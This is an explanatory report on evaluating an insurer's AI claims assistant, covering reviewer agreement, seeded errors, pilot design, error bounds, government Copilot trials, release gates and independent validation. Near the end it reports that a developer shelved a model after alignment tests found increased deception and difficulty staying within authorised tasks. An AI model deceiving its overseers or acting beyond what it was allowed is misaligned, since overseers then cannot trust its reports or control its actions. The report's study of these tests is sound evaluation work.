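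The adjuster's first screen could show the invoice total, the amount requested, the date of loss, the policy dates and the customer's confirmation, with no summary from the assistant. Taillandier and colleagues also suggest changing one input to see whether the decision changes as it should. If a tester moves the date of loss to a week before the policy began and the assistant still opens a request, its explanation for the original decision deserves little trust.

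### Measuring agreement between two reviewers

Raw agreement between two adjusters, like agreement with an automated judge, can look high simply because most replies are right. Suppose two adjusters each mark the same 200 replies separately:

| | Second adjuster passes | Second adjuster rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First adjuster passes | 182 | 8 |
| First adjuster rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 184 replies, or 92 percent. But two people who each rejected 5 percent of replies at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

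kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is very low.

A low agreement score doesn't always mean that reviewers disagree. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people rated how faithful 100 answers were to their sources, and a similar measure of agreement came out at 0.01. The average rating was 4.78 out of 5, so the ratings varied too little for the measure to detect much agreement. The study reasonably calls this an artefact of the scores, but a sample with hardly any bad answers also can't show whether the raters would have agreed about one.

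When one annotator for *ragR* (2026) judged every statement supported, kappa became uninformative. The study also used AC1, which is more reliable when most ratings fall in one category. For the two adjusters, AC1 would be 0.91, which looks excellent, but both rejected only 2 of the 18 replies that either of them rejected. The insurer should also report that fraction and measure agreement on a set with more wrong replies.

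### Seeded errors

Both adjusters could also accept the same plausible mistake, and no measure of agreement would reveal it. The insurer can find out how many errors reviewers miss by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs.

Suppose someone outside the review team adds 40 drafts, each with one planted error, to 600 real ones. The reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65 percent, and also find 13 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the real drafts contain an estimated 13 / 0.65 = 20 errors, so the reviewers have probably missed about seven.

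Forty seeds give only a rough catch rate. The 95 percent interval for 26 out of 40 runs from about 50 to 78 percent, which puts the estimate of real errors between 17 and 26. The range is wider still because chance also affects which real errors the reviewers found.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the answer depends heavily on this:

| Share of real errors that reviewers catch | Estimated real errors | Missed |
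| --- | --- | --- |
| 78% | 17 | 4 |
| 65% | 20 | 7 |
| 50% | 26 | 13 |
| 40% | 33 | 20 |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how much detection can depend on the type of error, though its reviewers were AI models rather than people. Among the study's 145 planted errors, the better of two models caught about 70 percent of the faulty statistical claims, but neither caught any of the reversed trends. A test with only faulty statistical claims would have made that model look like a fairly good reviewer.

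The insurer should therefore copy its seeds from mistakes the assistant made in earlier tests, keeping the assistant's polished style and roughly the same mix of mistakes. It should also count how many good drafts the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 seeds. Someone must remove every seed before it can reach a customer.

### Why reviewers stop checking

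Review can be worth the effort. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The paper also describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, the insurer's adjusters would need 1,500 hours a month to edit 20,000 drafts, so they will be under pressure to go faster.

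Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after bad advice. Under time pressure, these errors were larger but no more frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less.

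Even a reviewer with no bias may decide to stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and check the result. For a worker who uses the AI, the net value of checking is

(1 − *p*) × *V* × *φ*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *V* is what catching an error is worth to the worker after the cost of redoing the task, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* finds an error, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of that effort. The model assumes that the first bit of effort is the most productive, so if that isn't worthwhile, the worker doesn't check at all.

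Making an assistant more accurate can lead reviewers to stop looking for the errors that remain. Suppose one minute of checking finds 30 percent of errors, and catching an error is worth an hour of effort to an adjuster. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, that minute of checking is worth 0.10 × 0.30 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so the adjuster checks. If the vendor improves the assistant and only 3 percent of drafts are wrong, the same check is worth about half a minute, so the adjuster stops. The insurer would still want the check, because catching an error might be worth ten times as much to it.

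In the model, better checking skills and rewards for visible checking encourage workers to verify, although the effects differ from worker to worker. Tight time limits and an inflated view of the AI's accuracy discourage them. An adjuster paid for each rejected draft will reject good ones, so paying for seeded errors caught, with a deduction for good drafts rejected, seems better.

This is theory, and Huang and colleagues don't present their data exercise as a test of it. They fitted the model to one clinician's results, which imply that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The clinician got about 15 of 38 cases right with the AI's help, and the AI alone got about 14 right, so the estimate rests on a difference of about one case.

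The insurer can easily test the prediction about rare errors by giving one group of adjusters ten seeds per 100 drafts and another group two, then comparing their catch rates. A one-off test with many seeds may overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate, since the 40 seeds in the earlier example roughly triple the number of errors they meet. Adding a few seeds a week to ordinary work would give a more realistic figure.

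Asking adjusters whether they still check carefully is unlikely to work. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong.

Courts are nevertheless starting to rely on human checking. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, proposed that a person verify every citation and quotation in filings prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* (2026), which describes the proposal, objects that a safeguard doesn't scale if it depends on a tired person remembering to check. The paper presents an automated fact-checker as the alternative, so it isn't a neutral source, but the insurer's numbers support the objection. With 300 hours a month for review, adjusters could spend 4.5 minutes on each of 4,000 drafts or 54 seconds on each of 20,000.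 Reviewing 4,000 is better if they include every payment request, every flood question and every draft that an automated check has disputed, plus a random sample of the rest.

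## Running a pilot and reading its results

The insurer plans to let customers in one region use the assistant for two months while adjusters check its drafts. The insurer can learn only from real use whether customers understand the replies, whether they phone anyway, and how adjusters treat drafts at the end of a working week. Systems tend to look better in a pilot than after rollout, so before the pilot starts, the insurer should decide how to run it and what will count as success.

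### Why pilots flatter

Much of the public evidence comes from government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Staff often volunteered for these trials. Participants in the Australian government's trial nominated themselves, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* lists as a source of bias. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, by the UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025), volunteers received about 70 percent of the 1,000 licences and filled in 82 percent of the diaries the department analysed.

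Using volunteers may skew satisfaction results less than critics assume. The department gave the other licences to randomly chosen staff, and their satisfaction didn't differ significantly from the volunteers'. But only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff returned usable diaries, and those who disliked the tool may not have bothered to return one.

Pilot participants also get easier work and more help. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) describes an eight-week Copilot pilot at North Carolina's transport department. The department offered live training, office hours and weekly answers to common questions, and told participants to avoid high-risk uses such as handling confidential information. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results cover low-risk work by well-supported staff.

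The insurer's pilot also has limits. If it runs in May and June, it will include few claims for burst pipes. Fraudsters may not have heard of the assistant, or may wait until it covers the whole country. A customer who is falsely promised flood cover will probably rate the assistant highly. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, 72 percent of respondents were satisfied with Copilot and 43 percent said they had seen no false information from it, but the department couldn't tell how many of those had missed it.

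### Choosing a design

The insurer could run its pilot in any of these ways.

| Design | In the insurer's case | What it can show | Cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open trial | Anyone in one region can use the assistant | Practical problems and common errors | Cheap, but has no comparison group |
| Shadow trial | The assistant drafts replies to live questions, but customers see only staff replies | Errors on current traffic, without harm to customers | Staff still do all the work, and customers' reactions stay unknown |
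| Staggered rollout | Regions start a month apart, in random order | Changes in complaints and repeat calls, compared with regions still waiting | Slow, and one storm can distort a comparison of six regions |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which customers get the assistant | The difference the assistant makes | Two services run side by side, and the insurer needs many cases |

An open trial can be very informative if it is large and someone checks the answers. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of a chatbot for questions about tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, and the team measured accuracy, safety and users' trust. Without a comparison group, though, an open trial can't show whether people would have done better with the ordinary website.

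Hospitals call a shadow trial a silent trial. The model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians can't see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model scored 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 in the silent trial, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial cases. An open trial might have revealed the same fault, but only after doctors had seen useless predictions about their patients.

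Shadow trials work less well for a chat assistant. The assistant can draft a reply to a customer's first message, but the customer then responds to what the adjuster wrote, so the assistant's later drafts continue a conversation that its own replies would have changed. The results are therefore most reliable for first replies and for reading documents. The insurer must also make sure the shadow copy can't open real payment requests.

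A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the assistant does better than staff. If customers choose for themselves, the assistant may get more of the confident writers with simple claims, which would make its results look better. Suppose staff give wrong answers in 5 percent of conversations and the insurer hopes the assistant will do so in 3 percent. The insurer needs about 1,500 marked conversations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If two adjusters each spend three minutes on every conversation, marking all 3,000 would take them a combined 300 hours. The adjusters shouldn't know which replies came from staff.

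It seems sensible to run a shadow trial first, since it is the only design here that can reveal a serious fault before a customer encounters it. A small randomised trial can follow.

### What a clean pilot establishes

Suppose adjusters check 600 pilot conversations and find no serious errors. The head of claims may want to tell the board that the assistant doesn't make them. The earlier bound for clean tests gives a much weaker conclusion. It comes from setting the chance of *n* clean conversations, each with a chance *p* of a serious error, equal to 5 percent:

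(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". For 600 conversations it gives an upper limit of 0.5 percent, or 100 serious errors a month at the insurer's volume. An assistant with that error rate would have a clean pilot only one time in 20, so 0.5 percent isn't the most likely rate. But an assistant that made 20 serious errors a month (one in 1,000 conversations) would have a clean pilot 55 percent of the time.

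To show that the rate of serious errors is below one in 10,000 conversations, or two a month, the insurer would need about 30,000 conversations without one. A shadow trial on all its traffic would collect those in six weeks, but two adjusters would need 3,000 hours in total to mark them. If they found one serious error, the insurer would need about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same claim. Restricting what the assistant can do is usually cheaper than testing on this scale.

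The bound is also valid only if reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 65 percent, as in the earlier example with planted mistakes, the upper bound rises to about 0.77 percent, or 154 errors a month. If nobody measures the catch rate during a pilot, the correct bound could be far higher than the one the formula gives.

Another assumption is that the pilot's conversations resemble those after rollout. About 30 of the 600 would normally concern gradual water damage. If all 30 are clean, the error rate on such questions could still be nearly 10 percent, or about 95 errors in the 1,000 such conversations each month. If the insurer left these questions out of the pilot because they were difficult, the clean result is no evidence that the system handles them correctly. The same is true of forged invoices if nobody sent one during the pilot.

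The formula also treats the conversations as independent. If one customer accounts for 40 of them, the pilot provides less evidence than 600 independent conversations would. All 600 must also come from the same version of the system.

### Whether users can judge the benefit

Organisations often judge a pilot by asking users how much time they saved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether such estimates are accurate. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced software developers work on 246 of their own tasks, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (restated in METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so METR would have reported a success if it had relied on a closing survey.

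In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns about posts that present the 18 percent as an established gain.

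METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger than its estimate. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

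METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. METR (2025) had already called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". That seems right, although the direct evidence for both comes from the same 16 developers. The slowdown was specific to particular tools, and newer tools have made it out of date, but better tools don't obviously make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them.

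The insurer should also randomise early, because once adjusters depend on the assistant, few will agree to work without it.

Even an accurate measure of speed may overstate the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the size of these answers, and its staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. But a gap between speed and value is plausible. In the later experiment, some developers said they took on different kinds of task when they had AI, and extra work isn't always needed. If the insurer counts replies sent, an assistant that takes five messages to answer one question will look productive. The insurer should instead count claims that customers and adjusters resolve correctly, and measure how long each takes from start to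 finish.

### The Copilot trials

In October 2025 the UK government announced that Copilot could save NHS staff 43 minutes a day. Its press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, described a trial with more than 30,000 staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* that NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff in June 2026, in a deployment worth roughly £120 million.

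Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) notes that participants estimated the savings themselves. The sample may also have been very small. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* relays a *Private Eye* story based on a freedom-of-information request. According to that story, the figure came from just 86 case studies that participating organisations had put forward, and Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot rollouts, wrote the evaluation. Office Watch is a critical secondhand source, so the insurer shouldn't treat these details as settled.

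The press release's numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to the press release, a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. Saving 43 minutes a day over 20 working days comes to about 14 hours per person, so 400,000 hours would cover about 28,000 people. That is close to the number in the trial and a small fraction of the staff now getting Copilot.

Other parts of the UK government published more about their methods. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with staff who didn't have Copilot. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

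| Trial | Basis of the estimate | Saving per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHS | Participants' own estimates | 43 minutes |
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users' own estimates, in time bands | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | Participants' own estimates, adjusted for uneven use and survey bias | About 12 minutes |

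The savings get smaller as the methods get stricter. This could be a coincidence, because the staff, dates and definitions also differ, but it's what one would expect if keen users exaggerate.

The 19 minutes may not belong in the comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated savings for eight types of task, and those estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155. The headline figure therefore seems to be a saving per type of task, but that would imply a total of more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. The estimate was 11 minutes before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, reasoning that keen staff would otherwise spend longer on these tasks. They may be right, but nobody had measured the two groups before the trial, and random allocation would have made the adjustment much less important.

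None of these four figures comes from timing anyone's work. Neither does the saving of 56 minutes a day reported by a government trial of coding assistants (covered in Markson (2025), *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). According to the trial's own report, *AI coding assistant trial*, the usage data came from the software, but the data on time saved came from surveys. Developers' estimates of their own speed are weak evidence, given the results of METR's experiment.

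The Department for Business and Trade did more to check what users told it. Its diaries recorded how long each task took with Copilot, how long the user thought it would have taken without, whether the user kept the output, and whether the task was one they would normally do. If the user discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as lost. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6. For generating images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of half an hour. (The method may be a little harsh, since some of the new tasks may have been worth doing.)

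The department also watched six users and five non-users do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Accuracy scores run from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
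| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to draw firm conclusions from, and the users may have been worse at Excel. But a satisfaction survey couldn't have revealed the possibility that Copilot helped people produce slides faster but much less accurately, or that it slowed down data analysis when users thought it had sped it up. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, but it had collected little data on that question, so this isn't evidence that productivity stayed the same.

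The insurer can copy the method cheaply. It can time a random sample of claims handled with and without the assistant, including the time adjusters spend correcting drafts. Someone who doesn't know which claims used the assistant can then check the outcomes.

### How expectations change with use

Shoghli and colleagues surveyed staff at North Carolina's transport department before they got Copilot and again in the pilot's last week. They analysed answers from 124 people, whom they grouped by initial score into 35 sceptics, 70 cautiously positive users and 19 champions. By the end, 14 of the sceptics (40 percent) had become cautiously positive, and 13 of the champions (68 percent) had moved to a less enthusiastic group.

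Some of this movement is probably noise, so it may not show that experience tempers both hype and cynicism. Anyone who gave unusually high answers in the first survey was likely to give lower ones in the second, even if Copilot had changed nothing. Some people also moved towards the extremes, with nine cautiously positive users becoming champions and eight becoming sceptics. Overall, the number of champions fell only from 19 to 15, and the number of sceptics from 35 to 31.

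The drop in perceived usefulness is firmer evidence. The average score fell from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5, a statistically significant change, while trust and the intention to use Copilot barely changed. Staff apparently found it somewhat less useful than they had expected but still wanted to use it. The size of the drop is uncertain because there was no comparison group and the second survey asked about experience rather than expectations.

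The change was clearest for particular tasks. Among people whose overall view held steady or improved, 71 percent had expected to use Copilot for data and charts, but only 44 percent reported doing so. That fits the slow, inaccurate Excel work in London. An average satisfaction score alone would not have shown this.

Concern about accuracy fell as well, from 76 to 46 percent in the same group. The survey didn't measure how accurate Copilot was, so the drop could mean staff had learned where to trust it or had stopped noticing its mistakes. The insurer can tell which by asking adjusters, before and after the pilot, what share of drafts they think are wrong, and comparing their answers with the share an independent check finds.

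An organisation running a pilot should ask its first survey question before anyone gets access. The Department for Work and Pensions asked users near the end of its trial to recall how interested they had been at the start. Half said they had been extremely interested, and 77 percent said they were extremely interested in keeping their licence. Interest may well have grown, but people's memory of their earlier views is a poor baseline.

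### Why results shrink after a pilot

Public programmes that do well in a trial can disappoint at full scale, partly because people notice and expand the trials that went best. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared academic studies of "nudges", such as reminder letters, with 126 trials that two large US teams ran for governments. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 points in the teams' trials. Selective publication explained most of the gap.

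The same applies to AI. Suppose the insurer pilots five assistants, each right 95 percent of the time, and marks 200 conversations for each. The highest of the five scores will be about 97 percent on average, through luck alone. If the insurer relies on that score, it will expect roughly 640 wrong answers a month and get 1,000. It can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new conversations.

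A programme's results can also change when a different organisation runs it. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied a programme that gave schools extra teachers on short contracts. The trial randomised which schools got a teacher and whether a charity or the government ran the programme there. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but not in the government's. The policy was the same in both, so the problem was probably how the government ran it.

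A school system that needs thousands of extra teachers may have to hire worse ones, but an organisation can use the same language model after rollout as in the pilot. Human review of the model's work is harder to scale up. With 300 hours a month for review, adjusters could spend an hour on each of 300 conversations in the pilot, but only 54 seconds on each of 20,000 after rollout. If the assistant is wrong in 3 percent of conversations in both periods, and adjusters catch 65 percent of its errors in the pilot but 30 percent after rollout, the share of conversations in which an error reaches the customer doubles, from about 1 to 2 percent.

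Scale can also attract attackers, since a reusable forgery is worth more once the assistant handles claims for the whole country.

Unlike reminder letters, AI systems often improve during a trial. METR's results suggest how much can change in a year. A disappointing pilot's results may therefore be out of date by the time the insurer reads the report, and it would be a mistake to drop the project for good because of an old model's errors. But in the example above, the vendor would have to halve the assistant's error rate just to offset the weaker review. A new version may also be better on average but worse on flood exclusions.

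Updates to the assistant also make the pilot's evidence harder to use. If the vendor updates it every month and the pilot handles 300 conversations a month, each version will handle only 300 conversations. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate will stay at 1 percent. The insurer could ask the vendor to freeze the version for the whole pilot, except for urgent security fixes. If it wants a newer version for the rollout, it can test that version on the saved pilot conversations, then run a short shadow trial on live traffic. After that it can expand in steps, perhaps to a tenth of customers and then a third, and measure the adjusters' catch rate at each step before expanding further.

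## Making the decision: practices meant to curb overconfidence

Suppose the insurer's pilot ends with satisfied customers, faster replies and no serious error in the 600 conversations that adjusters checked. The head of claims wants to offer the assistant to every customer next month. Pilots tend to make a system look better than it is, and most of the people in the meeting have spent months working on this one, so they may expect more from the assistant than the evidence supports.

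*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 84 percent of executives trust AI's accuracy, while 26 percent said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. These figures don't prove overconfidence, because an AI system can be right nearly all the time and still make one embarrassing error. Proving it would require comparing what executives expected with what happened.

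Some of the practices below try to change what decision-makers believe. Others restrict what they can do while they still believe it.

### Release gates

A release gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if stated evidence is available. The insurer's gate is the set of pass marks that the head of claims signed before testing. Its limit of six errors in 600 would nearly always stop an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time, even if everyone in the meeting feels sure it is ready. The gate works only if managers don't raise the limit after seeing the score.

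A gate also has no effect on projects that never go through it. In a poll of technology executives by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), 52 percent of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. According to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, IBM, which sells software for governing AI, recommends minimum requirements that agents must meet before going live and warns companies against treating policy documents as active controls.

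### An automated gate over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) lists every decision that one automated gate made over four weeks. The gate tested a chat assistant for marketing analytics that its makers used internally but had not yet released to customers. Each time developers merged a change into the main version, software ran a set of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133. These included ordinary requests, long conversations, trick questions about features that don't exist, and attacks.

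| Measure | Pass mark | Range over 38 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept in long research conversations | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Response time that 95% of replies beat | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Replies citing a source where one was needed | At least 80% | 50–100% |

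The gate was set to promote a version that met every pass mark, roll back one that scored below 70 percent of any pass mark, and hold anything in between for engineers to examine. It returned 36 promotions, two rollbacks and no holds. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the replies that needed a source cited one; by the third run, all of them did.

The gate therefore rejected two faulty versions that ordinary software tests would have passed. Maiorano also calculates that, without the measure for sources, the gate would have promoted two "severe" failures. That result is close to circular, because "severe" means falling below the gate's own rollback line, and versions did so only on the measure for sources. The results also do not show whether the 36 promotions were right, because no customers used the system. The gate issued no holds, so the study provides no evidence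 about borderline results, the ones managers are most likely to argue over.

The pass marks were lenient too. Maiorano set the mark for completed tasks at 80 percent because the system was already scoring about 92 to 95. A mark chosen this way can catch a version that suddenly breaks, but it isn't based on how many failures users can tolerate. A system could meet the safety mark even if 15 of the insurer's 300 attacks succeeded.

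Maiorano then had two people and a language model judge 60 replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 and passed 40. One person agreed with the gate on 66.7 percent of the replies, the same score as someone who accepted every reply. The model accepted 13 of the 20 failures, mostly because the gate had rejected them for being slow, which doesn't show in the text. But the model also rejected nine of the 40 passes, for faults such as invented features and replies that stopped halfway. Maiorano reasonably concludes that a gate should combine the two kinds of check. The nine replies the model rejected matter more to a deployer than the 13 failures it accepted, because the gate had let those nine through.

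The gate itself needs testing. The study's published pseudocode treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time. Run as written, it would have promoted none of the 38 versions and rolled back some for being fast. The recorded decisions show that the real gate didn't do this, but a gate copied from the pseudocode might. The insurer can check its own gate by submitting a version with a known fault, such as an outdated flood exclusion, and confirming that the gate rejects it.

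### Releasing on automated checks alone

Some companies let software make the whole decision. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which the technology news site VentureBeat questioned 140 of its readers and panel members. Of those whose organisations deploy AI agents, 56 percent allowed some changes to go live on automated results alone or were building systems to allow it within a year. That was down from 75 percent in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent.

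One month's change is weak evidence, because the two surveys used separate groups of volunteers and only about 118 of the August respondents had agents. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped from 31 to 59 percent that month. Such a large shift to one supplier's tools in four weeks is unlikely, so the August group was probably different from the earlier one. Plumb notes that the drop in automated approval also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases. A different share of these buyers in each group is therefore a less likely explanation, but other differences could account for the drop.

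In the August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test before release said that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed and then caused a failure that customers saw. Failure after a passed test is therefore a common experience, although the 61 percent is not the share of passes that were wrong, because a company with 50 launches needed only one bad one to count. Requiring a person's approval would help only if that person looks at something the software didn't, such as a sample of the conversations.

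### Independent validation in banks

Independent validation means that people who did not build the system and do not gain from its release test and challenge it. US banks have the longest formal experience of it, through rules for the statistical models they use for lending, fraud detection and capital. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the 2011 version with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

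The current text keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts at every stage of a model's life. The experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Validation generally comes before a model's first use. It covers the model's design and compares its outputs with real-world outcomes. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't reveal its code or data.

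The new guidance doesn't give validators a veto. A bank may also use a model before anyone has validated it, for example to meet an urgent business need, provided it considers the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the 2011 text detailed separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. The new text puts rigour ahead of organisational structure. That may suit a small bank where the best reviewer works for the head of lending, but it also makes it easier to appoint a reviewer who can't safely say no.

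Regulators can no longer criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they may still act on unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a plan to ask banks how they use such systems. An insurer that adopts the banks' approach for a claims assistant is therefore applying it to a technology the regulators left out, and has to write the power to block into its own policy.

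These documents record what regulators learned from supervising banks. That experience is useful, but none of the documents measures whether validation makes bankers less overconfident, or compares banks that had validators with similar banks that didn't.

### What EY's survey found

EY's September 2026 survey comes closer to evidence about AI. It covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

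| Finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Have a formal policy on AI governance | 98% |
| Have bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline | 47% |
| Have had an AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Can't detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems | 26% |
| Found problems where they put deployments through formal assurance reviews | 92% |

*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives the same figure for bypassing governance. When EY (2026) announced the survey, it said companies' controls aren't keeping pace with deployment.

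EY would benefit if readers agreed. *Next phase of AI governance* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), which reports the survey, comes from EY's assurance business, which sells reviews of this kind. EY's *Know Your AI* also advertises a service for making AI accountable. This interest is a reason to look closely at what the numbers measure, though it doesn't make them false.

The 47 percent is the share of companies that have bypassed governance at least once. A company that skipped the rules in only 3 percent of its launches would still have about a 46 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 launches. The 92 percent may likewise be the share of companies whose reviews have found a problem at least once. If each review had a 12 percent chance of finding a problem, a company would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one in 20 reviews. So the survey doesn't establish that companies routinely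 ignore their policies or that nearly every AI system fails review. But since 98 percent of these companies had a policy document, having one looks like very poor evidence of control.

Neely adds that the reviews later changed deployment decisions, which is the most direct evidence in the survey that scrutiny matters. But there was no comparison group, and the executives were describing their own companies. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a deployment decision. This is a good question for the insurer to ask its vendor and its own risk department.

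### Two developers and their outside assessors

Safety tests recently stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

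Dropping a planned release is expensive for a company with close competitors, so this is good evidence that test results can change a decision. However, OpenAI was judging its own model, and the reports don't show whether it set the standard before it saw the scores.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

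| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the developer can remove or delay | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

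Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The independence of any of these reports will depend partly on what the developers treat as confidential. Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it, because a report published after a release can't inform the release decision. Even an assessor who can publish freely has less power than someone who can block a launch.

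The insurer needs similar terms if it hires a firm to test the vendor's product. The contract could let the vendor remove trade secrets from the report, but not findings. It could also require a note wherever the vendor has removed something, and require the full report to reach the insurer before the release meeting.

### The pre-mortem

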